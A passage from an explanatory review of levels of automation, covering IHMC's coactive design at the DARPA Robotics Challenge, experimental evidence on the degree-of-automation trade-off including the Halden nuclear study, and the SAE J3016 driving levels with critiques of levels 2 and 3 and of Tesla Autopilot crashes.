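Evidence from robots is more encouraging. Shah (2011) tested Chaski, a program that makes a robot coordinate with a person as human teammates do. People working with it spent 85% less time idle than people who gave a robot step-by-step spoken commands. But a robot that doesn't need such commands is also more autonomous, so the reduction may come partly from autonomy and partly from coordination.

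### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The method's best-known application was in a contest for robots that could help after disasters, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The contest began in 2013 with a virtual round, in which 26 teams qualified to control the same simulated humanoid robot, Atlas. The robot had three tasks: walk over difficult ground, attach a hose and turn on a valve, and get into a car and drive it. Each team attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes per attempt and a delay of at least half a second on the link to the robot.

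IHMC won clearly. The top four teams' results, as Johnson and colleagues reported them in 2014, were:

| Team | Points | Falls | Bandwidth score (higher means less data used) | Time score (higher means faster) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 12 | 95 | 13,813 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute | 39 | 12 | 99 | 13,545 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 34 | 20 | 77 | 6,829 |
| TRACLabs | 30 | 19 | 98 | 16,171 |

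DARPA had restricted bandwidth to encourage teams to make their robots more autonomous. IHMC chose to use more data so that the robot and its operator could work together more closely, and still scored 52 of a possible 60 points.

The hose task shows how the team used its analysis. The engineers first recorded a successful sequence of grasping and lifting movements for the robot to replay automatically. The replay often failed because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it either. The engineers then let the operator see and approve each step, but the operator still had to abandon the sequence after a bad grip. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

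During the competition, the robot ran 50 of these sequences in the five hose attempts, and half needed no intervention. Eight failed to achieve their purpose, but the team recovered each time. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging an on-screen virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm couldn't reach the position. For the other 1%, the operator controlled individual joints directly. The team said it would have failed three of the five attempts without that option.

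These details are better evidence for the method than the winning score, because they connect particular kinds of support to particular recoveries. But the team was reporting on its own design, and Johnson and colleagues granted that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method.

Later in 2013 the teams moved to real robots for the trials, which had eight tasks, time limits and deliberately degraded communications. IHMC came second against 16 international teams, according to Johnson (2015). It came second again in the 2015 finals, where its robot completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds (IHMC, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)*, 2017). Inside Autonomous Vehicles reported in *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects* that only three teams' robots finished every task within the hour.

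Three high placings make it unlikely that IHMC was just lucky, but they can't isolate the effect of coactive design because the teams differed in many other ways. In the virtual round, the teams used the same robot but wrote their own software, and IHMC had put a great deal of work into walking. Of the nine teams in the published results, the two with the highest scores also fell the least. IHMC had also trained its operators on courses harder than it expected to face. Either advantage could have raised its score whatever method it used to design the interface.

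In the later rounds, the teams' hardware also differed. Boston Engineering's *Summary of Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Research and Findings* (2022) notes from observations on the field that each team had engineered its own controls, interface and autonomy. Success depended heavily on technique, training and practice in simulation. Johnson also listed reliable hardware and sound software practices among the lessons of the trials. Measuring the method's contribution would require giving it to some teams and withholding it from others with similar skills, robots and practice time.

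### Costs of the analysis

In 2018 the group restated its case in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools*, part of a journal debate about levels. The group proposed coactive design as a way to define automation by people's interaction with it, and interdependence analysis as a way to decide what to automate. That is a difficult decision to base on a table of coloured ratings.

The table takes a lot of work to fill in. With two parties, each capacity needs four ratings, because either party can perform and the other can support. If all five members of a team could take either role, each capacity would need 25. A task with 20 capacities would then need 500 ratings, and designers have to revise them as the system changes. They can reduce the number by ruling out unrealistic arrangements early. IHMC's team had only nine months to prepare, and IHMC believed the analysis saved time overall because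 the table helped the team avoid having to solve problems such as automatic hose recognition. IHMC did not measure the time saved, and the 2014 paper does not directly address how to limit the effort that coordination takes.

The results also depend on the analyst. A yellow rating could mean that a robot fails once in a hundred attempts or once in three, and the two cases would need different designs. An analyst who overlooks a bystander or a maintenance worker will also overlook what that person needs from the robot. Johnson and colleagues did not report having separate analysts rate the same task, so how closely two competent teams would agree is hard to know. Designers could reduce the problem by replacing colours with measured failure rates once they have a prototype, though some changes would be expensive by then.

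The method also doesn't produce a summary measure. A fire service choosing between two robots would have to compare two long tables, perhaps with different subtasks. It couldn't just count the green squares, because one unsupported weakness in gripping might matter more than ten strengths elsewhere. This is a serious drawback for buyers and regulators who want a short classification, but less of one for a team designing one robot, which needs the detail.

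Designers can use the two approaches together. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a report on AI assistants, includes both "level of automation" and "observability, predictability and directability" in its list of terms. It also advises designers to consider coordination between operators and assistants as early as possible.

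## From 2014: tests of whether levels predict human performance

A designer who raises a system's level of automation needs to know how its operators will perform, both while the automation works and after it fails. If the level alone predicts this, the designer can reject bad options before building anything. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether it does, mostly with students in laboratories. A team that combined 18 such experiments in 2014 found a fairly regular pattern, but researchers who work with nuclear plant operators doubt that the pattern applies to those operators.

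### The 1999 experiment

Endsley and Kaber's ten-level scale grades a system by who monitors it, generates options, selects one and implements it. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they tested the scale on 30 people doing a simulated control task. They made the automation fail several times so they could also measure how well people recovered.

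While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer implement actions. When the automation failed, people who had played no part in implementation recovered worse. Having the computer select the option reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but barely improved performance. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

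These results correspond more closely to the four roles than to the ten level numbers. On the scale, the person and the computer generate options together at levels 4, 5, 6 and 8. Other things being equal, performance should therefore drop at level 4, improve at level 7 and drop again at level 8. A designer who knew only that users were disappointed with a level 6 system couldn't tell whether to raise or lower the level.

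The participants were students with a single task, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when other work competes for an operator's attention.

### Degree of automation

The four-part profiles of the 2000 model are hard to rank, so researchers who wanted to ask what happens as automation increases combined stages and levels into one measure, the degree of automation. It follows three rules:

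- At the same stage, a higher level counts as more automation.
- At the same level, automating a later stage counts as more automation.
- Combining higher levels with more automated stages also counts as more.

The rules can't rank every pair of systems. Suppose one air traffic display automatically hides every aircraft except those on conflicting paths, while another shows all the traffic and suggests an instruction. The first has a high level of automation at an early stage and the second has a low level at a later stage, and nobody has a common unit for comparing them. The measure also gives only an order, so the gap between the first- and second-ranked systems may be much larger than the gap between the second and third.

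The theory predicts that as the degree of automation (DOA) rises, routine performance will improve and workload will fall, but situation awareness and recovery from failure will get worse. Its proponents call this the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise it as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Their example is a system that helps surgeons keep their bearings inside a patient's body. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but its errors should do more harm.

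The effect could come from complacency, poorer awareness or loss of skill, all of which the four-stage model's criteria already covered. An afternoon-long experiment can hardly measure loss of skill, so its results may understate the harm from automation over a long career.

A designer needs to know how much automation helps in routine use and how much it hurts after failures, not just that it does both. Suppose a more automated version of a system saves 10 seconds each time it works and adds 100 seconds each time it fails. It saves time overall if it fails in fewer than one use in 11, because at that rate the time saved in ten successful uses equals the time lost in one failure. If a failure adds 1,000 seconds, the limit is one in 101.

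### The 2014 meta-analysis

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey found 18 experiments published since 1990 that had compared at least two degrees of automation. Few had reported effect sizes, so the team couldn't average the effects in the usual way. Instead, they ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by performance, treating two conditions as tied unless their performance differed significantly. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to +1, to measure how well the two rankings agreed.

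Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which don't differ. The degrees rank 1, 2 and 3, while performance ranks 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Two of the three pairs are in the predicted order and one is tied. Corrected for the tie, tau is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

The team averaged these correlations across the experiments:

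| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Reported p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task after a return to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

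All five averages are in the predicted direction, but only the first is strong. The workload result is also weaker than reported, because its test statistic of −1.28 for 12 experiments gives a one-tailed p of about 0.11, twice the reported figure. Workload fell with automation in six of the experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four.

Endsley and Kaber's study was one of the two in which workload rose, with a correlation of +0.80. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that workload fell when the computer made the selection. The discrepancy shows how much reducing a comparison of roles to a single ranking can change the result.

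Ranking by statistical significance also discards the size of each effect. In an experiment with two conditions, automation that saves a second and automation that saves a minute both score +1 if the difference is significant. A real difference that a small experiment fails to detect scores 0, the same as no difference.

Onnasch and colleagues based their most specific advice on six experiments in which the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with recovery. They suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so people are less prepared for a failure when a computer chooses instead. They recommended keeping people involved in decisions and actions wherever manual recovery is a serious concern. They also doubted the common advice that a medium level of automation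 is best, because each increase seemed to have some drawback.

The evidence for the figure of −0.90 is very weak, since only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and Onnasch and Manzey co-wrote both. The boundary makes psychological sense and agrees with the 2000 advice to limit automated decisions in air traffic control, but two experiments from one group aren't enough to establish it as a general rule.

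### Evidence from professional operators

Jamieson and Skraaning observed that only four of the 18 experiments had used participants other than students. They compared those four with one of their own, in which licensed operators worked in a nuclear plant simulator. The correlations with degree of automation were:

| Participants | Setting | Routine performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
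| Military personnel without experience of the task | Commercial simulator | −0.82 | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel | Laboratory simulator with futuristic scenarios | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | Medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | Full flight simulator | +1 | Not measured |
| Nuclear plant operators | Full plant simulator | 0 | +1 |

Nothing in the table resembles the average pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the trade-off might help designers of simple work environments, but that little evidence supported it in complex ones.

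However, the zeros come from experiments too small to be good evidence for or against the trade-off. The first had six participants, and the second had three for each level of automation. Endsley has pointed out that performance in both tended to be worse with more automation, although the differences weren't significant (p = 0.16 and p = 0.07).

The nuclear experiment took place in 2002 at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) used it to test the lumberjack effect. Eight crews of three operators worked through plant procedures, once by hand and three times with increasing help from a computer.

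Each session began with a roughly half-hour check of the plant's pressure relief system. During the check one valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close another valve to block the flow. The experimenters then created a disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical fault, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown. Both made the stuck valve matter again, so a crew that hadn't blocked the flow risked losing coolant.

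Response times and task performance did not differ significantly among the four conditions. Situation awareness scores rose with automation, contrary to the prediction, and automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in those scores. The operators' opinions, however, fit the theory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reported in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that operators found cooperation with the computer harder as automation increased, and felt more of the difficulties that come from being out of the loop.

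The same presentation describes two exploratory studies that raise a more basic problem. In one, from 1998, three experts designed six realistic plant scenarios and classified each as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the classifications by counting and timing what the plant's automatic devices did, including its controllers, protections and programmed sequences. They tried many formulas, such as subtracting the number of manual interventions from the number of automatic actions. None matched the experts' judgement, and Jamieson and Skraaning could justify almost any classification by choosing a suitable formula. A prediction based on a plant's level of automation is of little use to experts if they can't agree on the level.

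In the other study, from 2009, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped it through failures. The researchers expected operators to lose track of events. They found 17 probable cases in the recordings, but after a closer look they concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

### Whether the nuclear study was a fair test

Wickens and colleagues welcomed a test with professionals but raised five objections to it. The first was that the lumberjack effect concerns people who rely on automation that stops working or gives bad advice. In the experiment, a valve failed, but the computer that guided the crew through its procedures kept working correctly. A working assistant might well help a crew cope with a broken valve, and a more capable one might help more.

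Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve did disable the automation, because the computer couldn't continue the procedure until the valve was closed. They added that many aircraft accidents start similarly, when a faulty sensor sends wrong data to software that is otherwise working as designed. Endsley accepted the other four objections but agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning on this one. Their experiment is realistic, but it covers only one kind of failure. Crews can see that they need to act when the computer stops, but they may not realize it when the computer recommends the wrong valve without indicating any uncertainty.

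The second objection concerned how situation awareness was measured. After each session, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues argued that this tested general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of awareness has been properly validated for process control, and that pausing a realistic simulation to ask questions would disturb the crew's work. They also noted that the 2014 team had accepted indirect evidence of awareness, such as failing to notice an automation error. Both criticisms seem right. The ratings are a weak measure of what operators knew at the critical moment, and counting a missed error as lost awareness comes close to assuming that lost awareness caused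 the miss.

The third objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' complaints about higher automation. They replied that the complaints could reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation. A designer should still take the complaints seriously as a sign that the crews and the computer were working together badly, even though the crews' measured performance did not decline.

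Wickens and colleagues also thought eight crews were too few to support a claim that automation had no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. They again found no significant differences in response time or task performance (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70), and calculated that they had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had assumed. This makes a large effect unlikely in these scenarios but doesn't rule out a smaller one, which could still matter in a nuclear plant.

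Endsley raised another limitation, which more data can't fix. Each crew faced a stuck relief valve in all four sessions, so after the first session the crew had reason to expect one. Jamieson and Skraaning had randomised the order of the conditions, and they reported that some crews never found the solution. But an experiment can surprise a crew only once, and the lumberjack effect should be strongest when a failure is rare and surprising.

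The last objection was that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test for a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning had acknowledged this in the published study, although their earlier table listed its result under routine performance. A related experiment in France measured both. It found that automated procedures made routine work significantly more efficient and had no detectable effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. This is only limited evidence of a benefit without a drawback, because most of the participants were engineers, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they didn't have to use the computerised procedures.

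The nuclear study is therefore a good reason for designers not to assume that the trade-off will appear in every control room. But it can't show that the trade-off is absent from professional work, and Wickens and colleagues also said that whether it occurs there is an open question.

Endsley argues that the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability, so a few experiments that fail to find it don't refute it. She also argues that accidents provide evidence missing from the experiments. In a published list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, she classified 58% as cases of poor situation awareness or pilots being out of the loop. These cases show that experienced professionals can lose track of automation. But the list leaves out flights on which pilots used the same automation safely and accidents that the automation prevented, so it can't show whether a higher degree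 of automation makes pilots more likely to lose track of it.

### The 2018 debate

The argument over evidence was part of a larger argument about whether levels were worth keeping. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue about a paper by David Kaber, with replies from other specialists.

Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results, but he thought it was too early to give up on levels. He wanted researchers to study more realistic tasks, describe levels in finer detail and take account of teamwork and trust. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he also wrote that descriptions of levels "have little import" for design if researchers can't connect them with observed performance.

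Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that finer levels would help, because they would need far more data. Fitts and his colleagues had called for such data in 1951, and in 1985 Price wrote that the figures needed to predict human performance in a new design did not exist and "probably never will". Three levels at each of four stages give 81 possible profiles, but the 2014 team found only 18 usable experiments from more than two decades, most of which compared a handful of conditions. Each type of work might also need its own results.

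They also described a meeting of petroleum engineers in September 2014. A group working on automated drilling had spent five or six meetings reviewing Sheridan and Verplank's levels and those of Endsley and Kaber. The group's speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found the idea of levels useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked him to confirm this, he said levels were an abstraction and not fit for designing drilling automation. One audience's silence is weak evidence, but these engineers had tried to use the scales and had no stake in the psychologists' argument.

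Other contributors put less weight on prediction. The engineer John Lee, quoted by EE World, argued that looking at a system from several perspectives may achieve more than refining the question of "who does what". The coactive design group proposed interdependence as one such perspective. Evan Byrne was more hopeful about models, and expected them to become more useful to designers as understanding of how people behave with automation improved. In his reply, Sheridan doubted that function allocation could become a science.

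Wickens defended degree of automation in his reply. The measure is less detailed than a four-part profile, but it produces a testable prediction. So far, that prediction has held up best in laboratory studies with students.

### Results that complicate the trade-off

Other experiments support parts of the theory but don't settle the argument. Tao compared emergency procedures for nuclear plants on paper, in electronic form and in a more automated computer system. With high automation, operators performed well and had less mental work, but their situation awareness was lower. The drop in awareness agrees with the 2014 average but contradicts the result from Halden. However, moving a procedure from paper to a screen changes both how operators see the information and how much of the work the computer does, and either change could have affected awareness.

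Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, found a disadvantage of high automation in routine work. Twelve pilots flew a simulated aircraft while watching a panel of lights and gauges and attacking targets on the ground. Only the targeting was ever automated. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot fired. With full automation, the computer also fired and the pilot monitored it.

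Pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster under partial automation than under full automation, even though full automation took over the last step and should have left them more attention for the rest of their work. Hancock had predicted that full automation would help with the remaining tasks, though he suspected that responsibility without direct control might be stressful. His result suggests that watching a computer make a serious decision can take more effort than making it oneself. The finding may not apply to long military missions, because each automated trial lasted only six minutes. The pilots' experience also ranged from under 100 to 5,500 hours, and few had flown highly computerised aircraft.

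Driving studies show that the effects of automation depend heavily on what else drivers do. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a meta-analysis, found that situation awareness deteriorates compared with manual driving when drivers take up other tasks. Vasta and Biondi (2025) began a newer meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because the results on workload still conflicted. Some studies had found that partial automation put drivers' workload at an unsuitable level, while others had found workload similar to that in manual driving.

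Nuclear engineers are also still preparing to test whether levels of automation predict human performance. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) links the need for this work to new reactors, whose developers have economic reasons to consider more automation than existing plants have.

### From experiments to design decisions

All these experiments compare systems with different amounts of automation, so they don't test whether using levels helps design teams more than another method would. If the trade-off is real, designers have a reason to think about what happens after a failure, but they could do that without a scale. A scale might still help a team describe its options even if there is no trade-off. No experimenter has studied a roadmap either, so the Defense Science Board's complaint that roadmaps lead programmes to neglect the operator remains untested.

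Even proponents of the trade-off have found that the degree of automation is not enough to predict performance. Angelia Sebok and Wickens built the lumberjack effect into three software tools for designers. To predict whether an operator will notice a failure, the tools also account for how conspicuous the signal is, how far it is from where the operator is looking, how much the operator expects it, and how busy the operator is. One tool ranked three designs for a cockpit flight computer in the same order as a panel of experts did, which is encouraging, although the experts' ranking was also a prediction.

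These additional factors give designers other ways to reduce the harm from a failure. Sebok and Wickens suggested a lower degree of automation where failures would be serious, displays that make the state of the process easy to grasp, and training in which operators experience a failure. A team can improve the display or the training without changing the level. It therefore can't compare the benefits of a lower level and a better display by running an experiment that varies the level but not the display.

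While helping to develop ideas for a highly automated nuclear plant, Jamieson and Skraaning had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with a single one that coordinates the rest. They also had to decide whether one operator should handle all communication with the automation, or whether the whole crew should take part and hear the replies. Two control rooms could differ in both respects and have the same level of automation. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels.

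## From 2014: the SAE levels of driving automation

Carmakers and lawmakers mostly use levels to classify products, so they need predictions of human performance less than designers do. In January 2014 SAE International, an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers, issued J3016, a standard that sorts automated driving features into six levels. The SAE committee largely adopted levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published, and added one for cars that can drive anywhere. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

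### How SAE divides up driving

The committee started from the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. It has six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, signals and the horn. SAE groups monitoring and responding as *object and event detection and response*. The dynamic driving task excludes deciding where and when to travel.

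A feature's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions it was built for, such as types of road, speeds, weather and lighting. *Fallback* is what happens when the feature can't continue because something has broken or the car is leaving that domain. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition.

To find a feature's level, an engineer asks whether it steers or controls speed, whether it does both at once, whether it also handles detection and response, whether it also performs the fallback, and whether its operational design domain has limits.

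| Level | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
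| 4. High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5. Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry on a motorway. A level 2 car may brake for it, but the driver has to be watching in case it doesn't. A level 3 car has to handle the mattress without help. If one of its radars fails, it signals the person in the driver's seat to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. That person is the fallback-ready user, who need not watch the road but must respond to the signal. A level 4 car would bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responded, so the person could be asleep. A level 5 car would do the same on any road and in any weather that a typically skilled driver could manage.

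The levels cover only sustained automation. Automatic emergency braking acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role, so a car with excellent emergency braking can still be at level 0.

SAE also assigns levels to individual features instead of whole cars. One car might have level 1 cruise control, a level 2 motorway assistant, a level 3 traffic-jam feature and a level 4 parking feature, and its owner could use all of them on one trip. This addresses the Defense Science Board's complaint about giving a whole vehicle one permanent level. But each feature still gets only one number, so the levels are much less detailed than the four-part profiles of 2000.

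### Two cars with the same hardware

Two cars with identical sensors and computers can be at different levels, because the level depends on the role the maker designs for the driver.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker designed the feature to do | Steer and control speed while the driver looks out for anything it misses | Do all the driving on motorways, and give notice before it stops |
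| What the person may do | Watch the road at all times | Read, but stay ready to take over |
| Who must make sure the car avoids the mattress | The driver | The system |
| Level | 2 | 3 |

Cars with features at different levels might drive identically on a quiet evening, and a passenger couldn't tell them apart. SAE International warns that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on its knowledge of how it designed, developed and tested the feature.

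Suppose the maker of car B is developing a version that will need no driver, and tests it with an employee at the wheel who watches the road and intervenes when necessary. The employee does much the same job as the driver of car A, but the prototype's feature is at level 4 because the maker intends to sell it as a level 4 feature.

A person's behaviour doesn't change the level either. If the user of a level 3 feature falls asleep, they are still the fallback-ready user and the feature is still level 3. A single failure doesn't change the level either. In SAE's example, a level 5 feature doesn't automatically drop to level 4 when it comes across a road it can't handle.

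A maker can't choose whichever level it likes, though. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, gave the example of a company that promises level 3 when its feature needs an attentive driver. She said that the feature would still be at level 2, that the company would risk serious liability, and that its competitors would probably expose it. These risks may deter an outright false claim, but they help less when a feature fails occasionally, because an outsider without the design documents can't easily tell a poor level 3 feature from a mislabeled level 2 feature.

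### What the levels do not mean

Many complaints about the levels concern meanings that SAE International explicitly rejects. According to the SAE committee, the levels are technical descriptions of features and don't address legal responsibility. They also don't rate performance, so a feature isn't unsafe just because it is below level 4.

The committee also calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers name the levels without ranking them. Level 4 isn't better than level 2, doesn't require more sophisticated technology and needn't come later. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, yet a level 3 car that copes with rain and mixed traffic on open roads is much harder to engineer.

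This caution is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The committee numbers the levels from 0 to 5, refers to "lower" and "upper" levels, and lists a step-wise progression among its improvements to the German scheme. At each level from 1 to 4, the system also takes over some part of driving that was left to a person at the level below. Readers therefore have good reason to see a ranking. The levels are best read as ranking the system's share of the driving task, but not safety, difficulty or usefulness.

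The shuttle shows another weakness of using a single number. A system's role and the conditions in which it performs that role are separate, and the committee acknowledges that it combined them into one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of any feature at levels 1 to 4 must therefore include its operational design domain. A level 4 feature might work only in a car park, only on a university campus, or across most of a city.

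SAE also advises against the word "autonomous", partly because people use it for everything from level 1 to level 5. It prefers "cooperative" for a car that depends on communication with outside parties for important functions.

In September 2026, BSI's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) still listed the 2021 text as current but under review. A revision is in progress, and DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, dates its start to August 2023. The levels have changed before, and *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) traced how successive editions incorporated what engineers had learned.

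### Level 3 and the person who isn't watching

Level 3 has attracted the most persistent objection. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, a co-author of the original ten-level scale, set it out in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2019). The definition relies on the fallback-ready user to respond appropriately to a request to intervene, but the attraction of level 3 is that this person can stop paying attention. They thought designers couldn't assume an appropriate response every time, and analysed ways to improve the definition.

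Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation. They took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing something that required them to look away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

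At 130 km/h, a car travels almost 100 metres in 2.7 seconds. If a level 3 car gives ten seconds' notice, the average driver has plenty of time to touch the wheel or a pedal. But the average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues also found that times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. Many of the participants were in simulators and knew they were in an experiment, so they may have been more alert than someone who has used the feature every day for a year.

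In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over control. A driver can therefore respond to a takeover request in time and still steer unsteadily for the next kilometre.

SAE has several replies. Wendling told SAE International that handing over when safety depends on an immediate reaction "doesn't make sense". In her account, a level 3 car has to manage the emergency first and hand over afterwards, as German law already required. In the mattress example, the car avoids the mattress and asks for help later if it needs any, so the person never has to swerve at short notice.

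Under the 2021 text, the maker can also plan for people who don't respond by adding what SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy, which stops the car in its lane and turns on the hazard lights. Some level 3 features can also pull over by themselves where there is a clear shoulder. They remain at level 3 if they can't do so everywhere, for instance on a bridge with no shoulder.

These replies deal only with the worst version of the objection, in which a car stops driving just before a crash. The failure mitigation strategy is optional and falls outside the levels, so two level 3 cars could respond very differently to an unconscious driver. SAE also expects the person to notice some mechanical faults, such as a broken suspension part, without any request from the car. And its definition requires the car to ask "within sufficient time", which leaves the maker or a regulator to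 decide how much time is sufficient.

The United Nations regulation for level 3 lane keeping, R157, requires the car to begin a manoeuvre that minimises risk if the driver ignores a request to take over, normally after at least ten seconds. The SAE definition of level 3 has no such requirement, so a car that meets R157 is considerably safer than the definition alone requires. The level number therefore leaves out something that a driver's life may depend on, which is a real fault in the scale but not necessarily in the car.

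### Level 2 and the leftover role

Canellas and Haga criticized level 2, where the driver must watch the road even though the car is steering. They compared this to sharing an assignment with a teammate who has all the instructions. You have none, but you must finish the work without notice if your teammate can't, and any failure will be your fault.

Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the driver is left with whatever the engineers couldn't automate: watching for events that the system may miss, deciding when the system is suitable, and taking over immediately. Canellas and Haga argued that people are bad at watching for such events and can't decide when the system is suitable without knowing its hidden limits. They added that SAE's rules make this harder, because one car can contain several features at different levels and the driver has to keep track of which is engaged.

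Canellas and Haga's main case was the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 while its Autopilot feature was steering. Tesla responded that the crash could have happened only if Huang wasn't paying attention. They rejected this defence because almost 70 years of research had made such inattention foreseeable. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that Huang had not reacted, probably because a game on his phone had distracted him. It also blamed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers.

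A much larger set of crashes points the same way. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, closed an investigation of Autopilot in which it had reviewed 956 crashes. It sorted 467 of them into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to | 211 |
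| The Tesla left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver accidentally switched off automatic steering | 111 |

NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot was too permissive and did too little to keep drivers engaged. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the change was adequate.

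The 111 accidental disengagements are especially relevant to the dispute about levels because the driver may have believed that the car was steering when it wasn't. That is a failure of communication between car and driver. A designer can make a change of control obvious in a level 2 car.

The figures are counts, not rates, so they can't show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than manual driving. That comparison would also require the distance driven with and without Autopilot on comparable roads. Tesla's cars also report crashes automatically, so investigators hear about more of them than they would from a maker whose cars don't.

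Investigators have since looked at other level 2 features. In January 2025 NHTSA expanded an inquiry into Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead. The inquiry followed two fatal crashes into stationary vehicles at night. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that the feature sold as "Full Self-Driving", which also requires constant supervision, had run red lights and entered the wrong lane.

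It is unclear how much the levels are to blame for this. If SAE deleted level 2, Autopilot would still steer and monitor its drivers as before. Cars at the same level also monitor their drivers in very different ways, and the level doesn't show these differences in product design. Wendling told SAE International in 2021 that every level 2 system on the road had some form of driver monitoring, but that people had defeated Tesla's by hanging a weight on the steering wheel. General Motors' Super Cruise used a camera that followed the driver's face and switched the feature off if the driver stopped paying attention.

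Canellas and Haga's argument about regulation is stronger. They pointed out that level 2 was the highest level that many American states allowed without formal regulation. A rule based on the SAE level gives a maker a reason to keep a capable feature at level 2 and leave the driver responsible, whether or not a driver can supervise it. But legislators chose to base rules on the levels, against SAE's advice that the levels impose no requirements.

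A common complaint about levels of automation is that they focus on the machine. This is true of SAE's names, such as "partial driving automation", but less true of its definitions, which list the driver's duties alongside the system's. However, the definitions don't include any check that a person can perform those duties together, so a system could meet the full definition of level 2 even if it made the driver fall asleep.

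### Names, numbers and "level 2+"

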